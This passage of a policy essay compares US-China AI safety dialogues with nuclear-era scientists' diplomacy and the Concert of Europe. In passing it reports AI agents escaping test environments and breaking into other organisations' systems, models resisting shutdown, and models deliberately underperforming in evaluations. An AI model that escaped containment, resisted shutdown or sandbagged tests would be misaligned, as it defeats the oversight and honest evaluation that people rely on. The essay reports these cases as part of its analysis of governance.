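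The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is weaker than for the one in Lima, where both governments published the same commitment. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no agreement about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. It isn't clear what a human would have to do, or what counts as a major action.

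BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned "minimum guardrails" or a session of the dialogue, though both governments had scheduled one for November. The two leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and they expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

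### Other reasons to talk

People other than scientists also gave the two governments a reason to discuss AI in 2026. The order of events helps to separate their influence from the scientists'.

The Trump administration had shown little interest in the scientists' warnings, but it began to act on the danger once an American company had demonstrated it with a powerful new model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview five weeks before the Beijing summit. In June the administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which Xiao describes as concerned with cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and malicious use. The scientists' London statement also came just after Mythos, so they and the governments were probably responding to the same event.

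Incidents explain more about the alert channel than the scientists' dialogues do. Writing on 3 September, before the Washington summit, Xiao describes how an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. A similar break-in could just as well happen in China, and officials did not need a scientific consensus to see why they might want to telephone each other. If the incident happened in the summer, it can't explain the agreement in May to start talking, but it made the case for a channel much easier to put to politicians.

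Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, said before the September talks that both governments wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, according to ThePrint. He said the Chinese side worried that the United States regulated its most advanced models too little. This is a more interesting fear than fear of a rival's weapon, because it would be fear of an accident that Americans did not want either. By then employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for the industry to slow down, so Beijing could hear the same worry from inside the American companies.

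Trade is the third explanation. The official who led the AI talks for Washington also led the trade talks, which ran at the same time. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and leaders need things to announce when they meet that often. A dialogue is easy to agree to because neither country has to lower a tariff to hold one. If relations had been as bad as they were at the height of the tariff war, there would probably have been no AI dialogue, whatever the scientists had agreed.

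Unofficial experts may still have affected the channel's design. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations posted online before the September agreement, proposes a voluntary channel between the two countries alone, limited to technical information and kept working through routine use. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. The official channel is also bilateral, and the governments have so far made no binding commitments under it. But the idea of a channel could also have come from the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Each government has published only about a sentence on the channel, too little to show whose design they used.

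### What the governments kept out

The talks left export controls, the main instrument of American policy, in place. Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that AI chips and export controls were still in dispute after the leaders met.

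Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes regular exchanges between technical experts in government, with no bargaining and with any talks on export controls held separately. Red lines and limits on releasing models might follow once the two sides trust each other more. The case for this separation is that a dialogue that had to settle the chip dispute first would never begin. The disadvantage is that Beijing sees Washington asking for cooperation on AI safety while trying to hold back Chinese AI, and can reasonably suspect that the request serves that aim. Bessent encouraged that suspicion on 20 November, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

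Chinese authorities have also added to the distrust. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using it. A company that believed this would be unlikely to want Anthropic's advice on testing.

Trump limits how far the talks can go. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In terms of the two-state example, Trump's remarks suggest that he values racing alone more than pausing together, in which case it makes no difference to him whether Xi is afraid. Xi's position is easier to hold,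 since the country that is behind has less to lose from a pause.

The alert channel has a more practical problem. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to trigger it, or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and begins to damage computers in Shanghai. The company has to notice and tell Washington, where officials have to decide that the damage is serious and then tell Beijing that an American product is responsible. Both the company and the government have a reason to wait, because the company fears lawsuits and the government would be describing a weakness to its rival.

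Beijing, meanwhile, sees an attack from American computers and has to guess whether somebody ordered it. Xiao warns that a government in this position may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. The unofficial recommendations would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. That is sensible in principle, but in the first hours, when a warning would be most useful, nobody knows whether the act is hostile. With an agreed threshold, such as any agent entering another organisation's systems without permission, a company would at least know when it had to report. The scientists are well qualified to write one, and Xiao suggests a joint technical group that could take up incident reporting and risk classification.

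Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to talk directly, and that they need to be able to do so without worrying that it will make future travel harder. These chances were shrinking even as the two countries' presidents planned to meet four times in a year.

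## How does the position of AI researchers differ from that of the nuclear physicists?

When the Pugwash conferences began in 1957, governments already knew that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, whereas AI researchers who warn of extinction or loss of control are describing something that hasn't happened. Compared with the physicists, AI researchers also work for different employers, meet under different rules and have much less time.

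### Evidence of the danger

The physicists could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and to fallout that anyone with the right instrument could measure. They mostly disagreed about quantities, such as how small an explosion a seismograph could detect. AI researchers have tests, incidents and forecasts, which are harder to interpret.

In an evaluation, a developer or outside group gives a model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, under controlled conditions. Success shows that the model can do the task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have set the task badly or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

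Evidence from incidents became much stronger in 2026. OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models after its agents escaped from their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents from Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems. In the five polls Hendrix compares, 55 to 77 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

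Chinese officials have noticed such reports too. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a framework that China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI published in September 2026. The framework covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed in tests and broke out of containment. The 2024 version listed AI that copies itself or seeks power only as a future risk. MIRI, a Californian institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, chose hopeful quotations, so the memo is a poor guide to Chinese opinion as a whole. But the framework shows a Chinese state body treating companies' reports as evidence.

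Forecasts are the weakest of the three, because nobody can check an estimated chance of catastrophe until it is too late to use it. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Their median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

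These differences make it harder to build a shared fear of AI than of fallout. The physicists' advantage was smaller than it looks, though. Hiroshima proved what a bomb does, but Soviet and American scientists had to argue from models that missile defence makes war more likely. And leaders who had seen the photographs of Hiroshima still built tens of thousands of bombs.

### How far do AI researchers agree?

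Estimates of how dangerous AI researchers think AI is depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey of about 2,800 AI researchers, half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the doomers' point of view. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also criticised the survey.

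A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only 3.4 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk, and another 4 per cent mentioned the difficulty of controlling AI. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation.

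The two results are compatible, since a researcher can think extinction 5 per cent likely and still worry more about fake news. But a minister who asked scientists what worried them most would hear mainly about people misusing AI, which may be another reason the IDAIS scientists got closer to official policy when they turned to misuse in London.

Opinion may have shifted since then. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. They could want that for several reasons, including worry about jobs, so the result doesn't show that half of them fear extinction.

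AI researchers disagree most about the worst outcomes. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mostly expected substantial harm but differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was, since there is no historical record to calibrate against. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom above 99 per cent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Bengio put it at 20 per cent in 2023. Yann LeCun thinks such fears are overblown, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

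More facts may not settle disagreements about existential risk from AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traced these disagreements to their roots and found that 40 per cent of the roots were claims about cause and effect, 26 per cent were forecasts and only 19 per cent were plain facts, although facts made up 39 per cent of the premises people argued from. Haas's definition of an epistemic community includes shared beliefs about causes, so the AI field as a whole does not qualify on the question of extinction, though the IDAIS signatories might.

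The arms controllers of 1960 had a detailed account of how one side's defences could push both sides towards war. AI researchers have no such settled account of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one in turn. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that there isn't even a clear framework for thinking about its likely outcomes.

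Because AI researchers disagree about the danger, a government can easily pick the experts it likes. The worried researchers can reply that the physicists were divided too, as Latter and Bethe were over the test ban. They can add that a government doesn't need to know whether the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent or 20, since no regulator would license an airliner with either level of risk. That is a strong argument for caution, but it depends on a rival being cautious too.

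### Who pays them

Most of the nuclear physicists worked for a state or advised one. The senior Americans whose talks helped Velikhov and Sagdeev, according to von Hippel and colleagues, had advised their own government on nuclear weapons. Officials who distrusted such advisers might suspect their politics, but seldom suspected them of commercial motives.

Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for companies that compete to build it, and many hold shares in those companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to slow it. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The roughly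 70 Manhattan Project scientists who petitioned President Truman over the use of the bomb in 1945 had no ownership stake in it.

In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. Within days Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for a slower pace.

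The American and Chinese governments both dismissed the calls for a slowdown. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" and refused to let China catch up, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering". Beijing had reason to be suspicious, because in his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the United States and the world. A Chinese official could easily read that as a proposal to stop the race while the Americans were ahead.

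The opposite suspicion, that companies exaggerate the power of their products, is also common. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security specialists, several respondents feared that policymakers who can't tell hype from fact will depend on what companies tell them. Sceptics can have a stake too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years before he left to found an AI company.

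Company employment therefore makes a warning easier to dismiss, especially for a foreign government. But state employment did not make the physicists impartial. The American weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and Zhu Guangya's group used its influence in Beijing to get more tests. Company scientists can also open their own work to inspection, which Wiesner and Millionshchikov could not do. In the same essay, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems on the same terms as employees. Professors such as Bengio and Yao are more independent, but they see less of the newest models.

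### The quarrel over copying

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors.

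Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in talks that July as a standard method. One American official said the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) says that each country has accused the other of stealing its technology.

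The Cox Report of 1999, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs, ended cooperation between the two countries' nuclear laboratories. Distillation may do more harm to contact between scientists, because anyone with an account can distill a model, whereas stealing a warhead design takes a spy. An American company now has reason to distrust any Chinese user who sends its model thousands of unusual questions, as a scientist testing the model for dangerous abilities would.

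Still, copying can give the two countries a common problem, because a Chinese model that learns from an American one may pick up some of the same flaws. Engineers in both countries would gain from comparing what they find. Neither government has put much emphasis on this argument.

### Meeting the other side

Soviet citizens needed official permission to go abroad, and a request to attend a single Pugwash meeting could go up to the party's Secretariat. Most Chinese people can travel, but the state has long restricted certain groups, including nuclear scientists and university researchers. In 2026 it extended the limits to private AI companies. Senior engineers were reportedly already unable to travel when Beijing announced new rules that took effect on 15 September. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes exit bans on people whom the authorities suspect of breaking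 rules on exports or technology deals in ways that could endanger China's industry or technology.

Later that month the Korean news site iNews24, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials had told some important figures in AI and chips, including founders of leading start-ups, that their families also needed approval to travel. Soviet authorities often kept a traveller's family at home, which gave the traveller a strong reason to return.

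China's system is narrower than the Soviet one, but it applies to the people the dialogues most need, such as engineers from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The new rules are also vague enough to worry a scientist who wants to explain a testing method to an American colleague.

An American professor needs no exit permit to meet foreign colleagues, but may be penalised for the contact afterwards. In 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over his ties to China, but dropped the case a year later. A 2022 law denies federal research grants to people in foreign talent programmes that Washington considers malign. Under export-control law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. A 2020 presidential proclamation kept out Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support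 the Chinese military.

On 12 June 2026 the American government went further and suspended access by any foreign national to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For nearly three weeks, Chinese scientists could not legally use those models to study their dangers.

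Scientists no longer need to travel abroad for much of their contact with each other. AI researchers post papers online within days of finishing them, and export controls generally exempt published research. According to Stanford University's AI Index, American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than researchers from any other two countries. In 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a site in Mexico City, partly because some participants had trouble getting American visas.

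Open-weight models have no nuclear equivalent. An American laboratory can download a new Chinese model and test it the same day, whereas von Hippel and Cochran had to wait for Velikhov to get them into Sary Shagan. These models are also widely used. Yang (2026) reports in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, grew from a small minority to a majority between February and September 2026.

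Scientists can reach the same view more easily now than in the 1960s. But papers do not replace private conversation with the same few people, which helped to change Soviet scientists' minds about missile defence. Beijing's limits on travel could have one advantage, since a delegate it allows to travel is probably someone it listens to. The Soviet record supports this, but it also shows that there were few such people.

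### What one side can check about the other

Nuclear explosions shake the ground and plutonium gives off neutrons, so the scientists of the 1980s could detect these signals with instruments placed near a test site or a warhead. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland showed that scientists could also use a sample of a reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactor had ever made, because neutrons change the trace elements in the graphite. According to von Hippel and colleagues, an American laboratory tested the method and found it accurate, but no treaty has used it yet.

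The building that houses a large AI project is also hard to hide. Suppose a treaty requires notice of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of its capacity would take about 8,000 years to reach that threshold. To reach it in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 such chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes.

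Satellites can find a site like that from its cooling equipment and power lines. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the total with the records of the few factories in the world that make advanced ones. Those records could provide a check on chip totals, roughly as Fetter's graphite does for plutonium, although China would have to open its own chip factories too.

Once the chips have been counted, the main gap is in verifying what they are used for. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI agents that do research, and these uses look much alike from outside the building. Seismologists monitoring a test ban had to tell a bomb from an earthquake, while inspectors monitoring an AI agreement would have to tell one computation from another. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the world lacks the technical tools to pace AI development deliberately.

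Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one way to verify how a model was trained. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep enough records of the training run to show inspectors how it produced that model. Such inspections could compromise secrecy, because the trained model is a file and an inspector who obtains it has the product. Scientists at Yalta could confirm that a missile carried a warhead without learning how to build one. AI inspectors would need a method that confirms a claim about a model without revealing anything else, and that works on hardware whose owner may be trying to cheat.

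Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by testing a model with agreed questions, without seeing the file. But the developer chooses which version they test, and the model may underperform on purpose.

Ownership adds a further difficulty for AI researchers. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) notes that states control nuclear arsenals, doctrine and command systems, whereas in AI the developers must provide transparency and access for testing. Gorbachev could lend Velikhov a cruiser for a day, but an American president who wanted to show Beijing the inside of a data centre would need the company's cooperation or a law to compel it.

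Of all the differences, the lack of tools to verify limits on AI is the biggest obstacle to turning a shared fear into a shared policy. Axios reports that the US Treasury told the companies America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and at present nobody could prove otherwise. The best answer comes from 1963, when governments that could not monitor underground tests banned all other nuclear tests. Limits on very large data centres might be a similar first step. Building the missing tools would also give Chinese and American scientists practical work to do together, as the seismic stations did for American and Soviet scientists.

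### How much time they have

The 1963 test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference, the ABM Treaty eight years after the Udaipur meeting, and the comprehensive test ban ten years after the seismologists reached Kazakhstan. The weapons changed in those years, but the missiles of 1972 were still recognisably the kind Ruina had described in 1964.

AI models change within months. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* began its survey in April 2026, when the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half, with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR, which runs the benchmark, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos to its results before the survey closed. Mythos 5 was on sale by mid-June, about two months after Anthropic restricted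 the preview as too dangerous for general release.

At that speed, scientists could spend two years agreeing on a threshold that models have already passed, as may have happened with the IDAIS red lines. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites one expert who thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War arms treaties. Amodei, quoted in TechRadar, estimates that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

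The speed of AI development helps scientists in one way when they want governments to take notice. Researchers who warned that AI agents might escape from their tests had examples within a few years, whereas nobody has been able to test the claim that missile defences make a crisis more dangerous. Governments can also move fast when they want to. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew their naval nuclear cruise missiles in the autumn of 1991 without waiting for a treaty or a way to verify the withdrawals.

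| | Nuclear physicists | AI researchers | Effect on a shared view of danger | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two destroyed cities and measured fallout | Tests, incidents and forecasts | Hinders, though less since the incidents of 2026 | The case against missile defence also rested on models |
| Agreement | Wide on what the weapons do, less on policy | Wide on misuse, very little on extinction | Hinders | Even the lower estimates are high for a catastrophe |
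| Employers | Governments, or universities that advised them | Often competing companies | Hinders, especially abroad | Companies can open their own systems |
| Accusations of theft | Spying, as in the Cox Report | Distillation through ordinary accounts | Hinders | Copied models may share the same flaws |
| Contact | Rare meetings under tight Soviet control | Papers and open models, but growing limits on travel | Helps scientists agree, hinders private talks | Those whom Beijing lets travel may have its ear |
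| Verification | Signals that instruments can measure | Countable chips, but hidden computations | Hinders most | Start with what inspectors can count |
| Pace | Six to ten years from meeting to treaty | Months between models | Hinders agreements, helps warnings get noticed | Governments have acted within weeks before |

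## Can scientists' networks replace the solidarity among statesmen that held concerts together?

One explanation of the long peace after 1815 is elite solidarity, meaning the shared outlook, manners and personal ties among the statesmen who governed the rival states of the Concert of Europe. Nuclear physicists and AI researchers, unlike those statesmen, have not governed countries. The leaders of the United States and China have little elite solidarity. Whether scientists could make up for its absence depends on how much it contributed to the peace after 1815, which historians dispute.

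### The men who ran the Concert

The Concert had no headquarters, staff or rulebook. In November 1815 Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia agreed that their monarchs or ministers would meet at regular intervals, and in 1818 they admitted France, which they had defeated three years before. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) lists 26 congresses and conferences that historians usually count as part of the system.

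The founders of the Concert of Europe included Prince Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, Viscount Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, and Tsar Alexander I of Russia. They had fought Napoleon together and then negotiated in person for months at the Congress of Vienna. They feared that another great war would set off another revolution. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, the powers also shared Christianity, the monarchical principle and some liberal values, which made negotiation easier.

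These men were the government or close to it, so they did not have to persuade a government that the danger was real. In 1821 the Greeks rose against Ottoman rule, and the Ottomans massacred Greeks and interfered with Russian shipping. Alexander prepared for war, but Metternich and Castlereagh persuaded him to hold back. The next year he told his foreign minister that he had followed Austria's policy only to keep Europe at peace, and that unity among the cabinets was the one guarantee of peace.

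### Why did the great powers hold back?

The historian Paul Schroeder doubts that solidarity was the main reason. In *The 19th-Century International System* (1986), he points out that statesmen had also longed for peace after the great wars of earlier centuries but got little of it. He also notes that the conservative spirit of 1815 did not survive the revolutions of 1848, but peace among the great powers did, for a few years. Despite fighting across central and southern Europe, by 1850 no great power had gone to war with another, no international border had moved and no treaty had lapsed.

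In a later chapter, *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, Schroeder credits a new set of rules instead. He argues that governments had learned from the Napoleonic Wars that conquest could not make them safe. They still competed, but for influence rather than territory. They restrained one another mainly by what he calls grouping, in which a state's partners jointly press it to keep to the treaties, as Alexander's partners did in 1821. He adds that the most reactionary great-power government of the period, Charles X's in France, also had the most dangerous ambitions abroad, so a ruler could hate revolution and still be reckless.

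In *Power in Concert*, the political scientist Jennifer Mitzen emphasizes public consultation. As Osiander (2015) explains in a review, she thinks that states which publicly commit themselves to a common goal and expect to meet again begin "to talk as if obligated" and find it harder to change course, whether or not they like or resemble one another. Buzan and Lawson (2016), also reviewing the book, note her argument that the meetings produced a thin social bond, from which solidarity then grew. If so, solidarity was a result of the Concert as much as a condition for it. Osiander is not fully convinced. He thinks the fear of revolution mattered more than Mitzen allows, and that she does not explain why the same powers failed to make such a commitment in the early 1850s, in a crisis much like that of the 1820s.

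Others think ordinary self-interest is enough to hold a concert together. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, argues that the settlement of 1815 enforced itself. It gave the strongest states enough to satisfy them, and it distributed territory so that any large change would hurt some group of states strong enough to resist, and everyone could see that they would resist. On this account, statesmen wanted the same things as their grandfathers but had less to gain from war. Gruner (1992) likewise describes the system as a reformed balance of power with built-in checks.

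Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, tested whether the balance of power explains four crises and found that it explains some of them well. In 1840 France threatened war when the other four powers moved against its client, the ruler of Egypt, but King Louis-Philippe gave way because France was not ready for "a struggle of one against four". In 1829, however, Tsar Nicholas I halted his army as it approached Constantinople, even though Russian officials expected no immediate resistance if it took the city. He preferred a weak Ottoman Empire to whatever might replace it, and his foreign minister, Count Nesselrode, feared that the other powers would eventually combine against Russia, a risk Napoleon would have taken. Rendall concludes that the balance of power restrained these rulers because they were cautious and easy to deter.

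The Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, which set Russia against Britain and France, is the hardest case for anyone who believes personal solidarity held the Concert together. Lascurettes blames the Concert's decline on the leaders who came to power after 1848, who had little experience of the system and had to worry about public opinion. But Tsar Nicholas I, whose rashness he thinks did most to provoke the war, had ruled since 1825, and Nesselrode was still his foreign minister. Lord Aberdeen, the British prime minister, had been foreign secretary in 1829. The war broke out despite the three men's experience of the Concert, although British public opinion did put pressure on Aberdeen, as Lascurettes's explanation would suggest.

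Solidarity among statesmen probably mattered less than its reputation suggests. It made leaders like Alexander more willing to listen, but four of Europe's five great powers were also broadly content with what they had. Kissinger (1956) warned that nothing was more tempting, or more dangerous, than to credit the success at Vienna to the process of negotiation. He thought that diplomacy depended on how the states were governed and how powerful each one was, and his warning also applies to meetings of scientists.

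If Slantchev is right, the case for scientists is stronger in one way, because there is less solidarity to replace. But Washington and Beijing would then need a settlement that satisfies both, and no network of experts can provide that. China is behind in advanced AI and faces American limits on the chips it can buy, so it has much more reason to want its position to change than Russia did in 1829.

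### A common fear

The rulers of the Concert learned to fear war and revolution from experience. Louis-Philippe, whose father died on the guillotine, called war "a dunghill exhaling corruption". No leader today has lived through a nuclear war or lost control of a powerful AI system, so somebody has to explain what either would be like.

Of the four things that solidarity is supposed to have done, scientists have done this one best. Rulers can accept scientists' explanations without sharing a religion, a class or a form of government. Gorbachev and Reagan had very little in common, but both spoke of the nuclear winter research as something to take seriously. Haas suggests that leaders listen because they want to reduce their uncertainty as well as gain power and wealth. Monarchs in 1815 knew what a revolution was, but few politicians today understand how an AI agent could escape from a test.

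Even among the founders of the Concert, though, a common fear did not lead to a common policy. After revolutions broke out in Spain and Naples in 1820, Austria, Russia and Prussia declared that the powers could bring a revolutionary state back into line, by force if necessary. Castlereagh accepted that a power might act when a revolution threatened it directly, but refused to make intervention a general rule. The powers never settled the question. *Vienna 1815* uses the term "European security culture" for the perceptions of vital interests that they shared, and notes that these often conflicted.

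Washington and Beijing could similarly both fear that terrorists will use AI to make weapons, yet disagree about whether to restrict China's open models or America's most advanced ones. The Concert set such a quarrel aside and kept cooperating on other matters. That worked because its members could handle a war scare over Belgium without agreeing about revolution in Naples. Setting the quarrel aside would work less well for AI, because the dispute is over who has to slow down.

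### Believable private information

A plausible benefit of solidarity is that people who trust one another can say privately what they would never announce, but the statesmen at Vienna misled each other a good deal. Russia wanted most of Poland, and Alexander boasted to the French envoy, Talleyrand, that he had 200,000 men there and anyone who wanted them out could try. Castlereagh spoke confidently of stopping a Russian invasion, although his prime minister did not think Poland worth a war. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance against Russia and Prussia, with whom they were still negotiating.

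The powers were no franker during the Belgian revolt of 1830. Russian diplomats assured the Dutch and the allies that Russia would send troops only with the allies' consent. At almost the same time, Tsar Nicholas wrote that he was prepared to act alone if he got the chance.

Scientists therefore do not have a very high standard to meet, and on some subjects they have done better than the statesmen. A government has less need to trust its rival's word when it can check for itself. Metternich had no instrument for observing Alexander's army, but American seismologists in Kazakhstan could record ground shaking near a Soviet test site, and American visitors could photograph the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

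These methods reveal what a state has, and sometimes what it has done, but not what it intends to do. The scientists have been a weaker source on intentions than diplomats, because they often do not know their own government's plans. A foreign minister may lie about those plans but usually knows them. The Chinese weapons scientists who passed on hints from their superiors were only messengers for the state.

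### The expectation that the other side will hold back

Statesmen in the Concert came to expect restraint partly because they had seen it. Russia had stopped short of Constantinople, and the victors had left France intact in 1815 and invited it to join them three years later. The statesmen also followed a rule against humiliating any great power, so a government that gave way in one crisis could expect decent treatment in the next.

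Scientists have no armies or data centres to hold back, so they cannot set an example of restraint. The best argument that they can still replace this part of solidarity is that verification makes it less necessary for a government to expect its rival to hold back. In the earlier example, two states can each pause or race. Each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that pauses alone gets 0. A government should therefore pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above one half.

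Suppose inspectors would catch a cheat early, so the other state could resume racing with only a small loss. The state that paused in good faith gets 0.8 instead of 0, and the cheat gets 1.2 instead of 2. If *p* is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 1.2*p* + (1 − *p*), so pausing is better whenever *p* is above one tenth. Two governments that each put the chance at 40 per cent would have raced without inspections. With inspections, pausing is worth 1.68 to each and racing 1.08.

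The numbers are invented, but they show that good inspections reduce both the trust that two governments need and what either can hope to win by cheating. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to abolish their medium-range missiles and let inspectors into each other's bases, even though their leaders had nothing like the common culture of Metternich and Castlereagh.

The argument depends on the paused state being able to catch up, which is doubtful if the cheating state was far ahead to begin with. It also depends on inspections that work, and at present nobody can reliably check what an AI data centre is computing. Scientists may be able to develop the tools, but leaders have to want an agreement enough to let inspectors in.

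The number of powers matters too. In 1840 four of the five great powers could make the fifth back down. If the United States or China broke an agreement on AI, no group of other states could put comparable pressure on it. Osiander questions whether such forums would work as well today, because most states now matter less to one another individually than the five great powers did, though that seems less true of the United States and China. Schroeder's account is more encouraging. He thinks Britain and Russia were so much stronger and safer than the other three that they settled matters whenever they worked together. Most other countries might likewise follow an understanding between Washington and Beijing, but it would depend entirely on the two restraining themselves.

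### The authority to commit a state

No scientist at Pugwash or IDAIS has ever been able to make concessions or sign alliances on behalf of a government, as statesmen could. Alexander could end the quarrel over Poland and Saxony by deciding to accept less. Castlereagh signed the secret alliance of January 1815, and his government ratified it as soon as the text reached London.

Velikhov came as close as any of the scientists to a statesman's role, but he could only advise Gorbachev. Neff's uranium plan went ahead because the man he approached, Mikhailov, was a physicist who also held a government post. Adler and Haas accept this limit, writing that epistemic communities are not philosophers, kings or philosopher-kings, because they deal with particular problems and do not run societies. Cooperation therefore depends on whether states use their power to support the experts' ideas. Haas adds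 that the distribution of power among states limits how much influence those ideas can have.

The strongest argument against substitution is that scientists cannot decide for their governments. A common fear, good information and confidence in the other side all help a government decide whether to act. The statesmen of the Concert could make that decision in the room, while scientists have to go home and make the case again to officials who did not hear the discussion.

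### What happens when leaders change

Leaders can also stop listening to scientists, as George W. Bush did over the ABM Treaty, and a new government may ignore the experts its predecessor trusted.

Ties among experts have suffered when relations between their governments worsened, as they did when détente ended. Those ties were fairly easy to repair, and scientists were in contact again within about three years, but they did not influence policy until Gorbachev took power.

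The statesmen's solidarity was not much stronger. Castlereagh killed himself in 1822, and onlookers are said to have hissed at his coffin because they thought him too friendly with foreign despots. His successor, George Canning, reportedly welcomed a return to "Every nation for itself and God for us all!" After 1822 the leading ministers almost stopped meeting in person.

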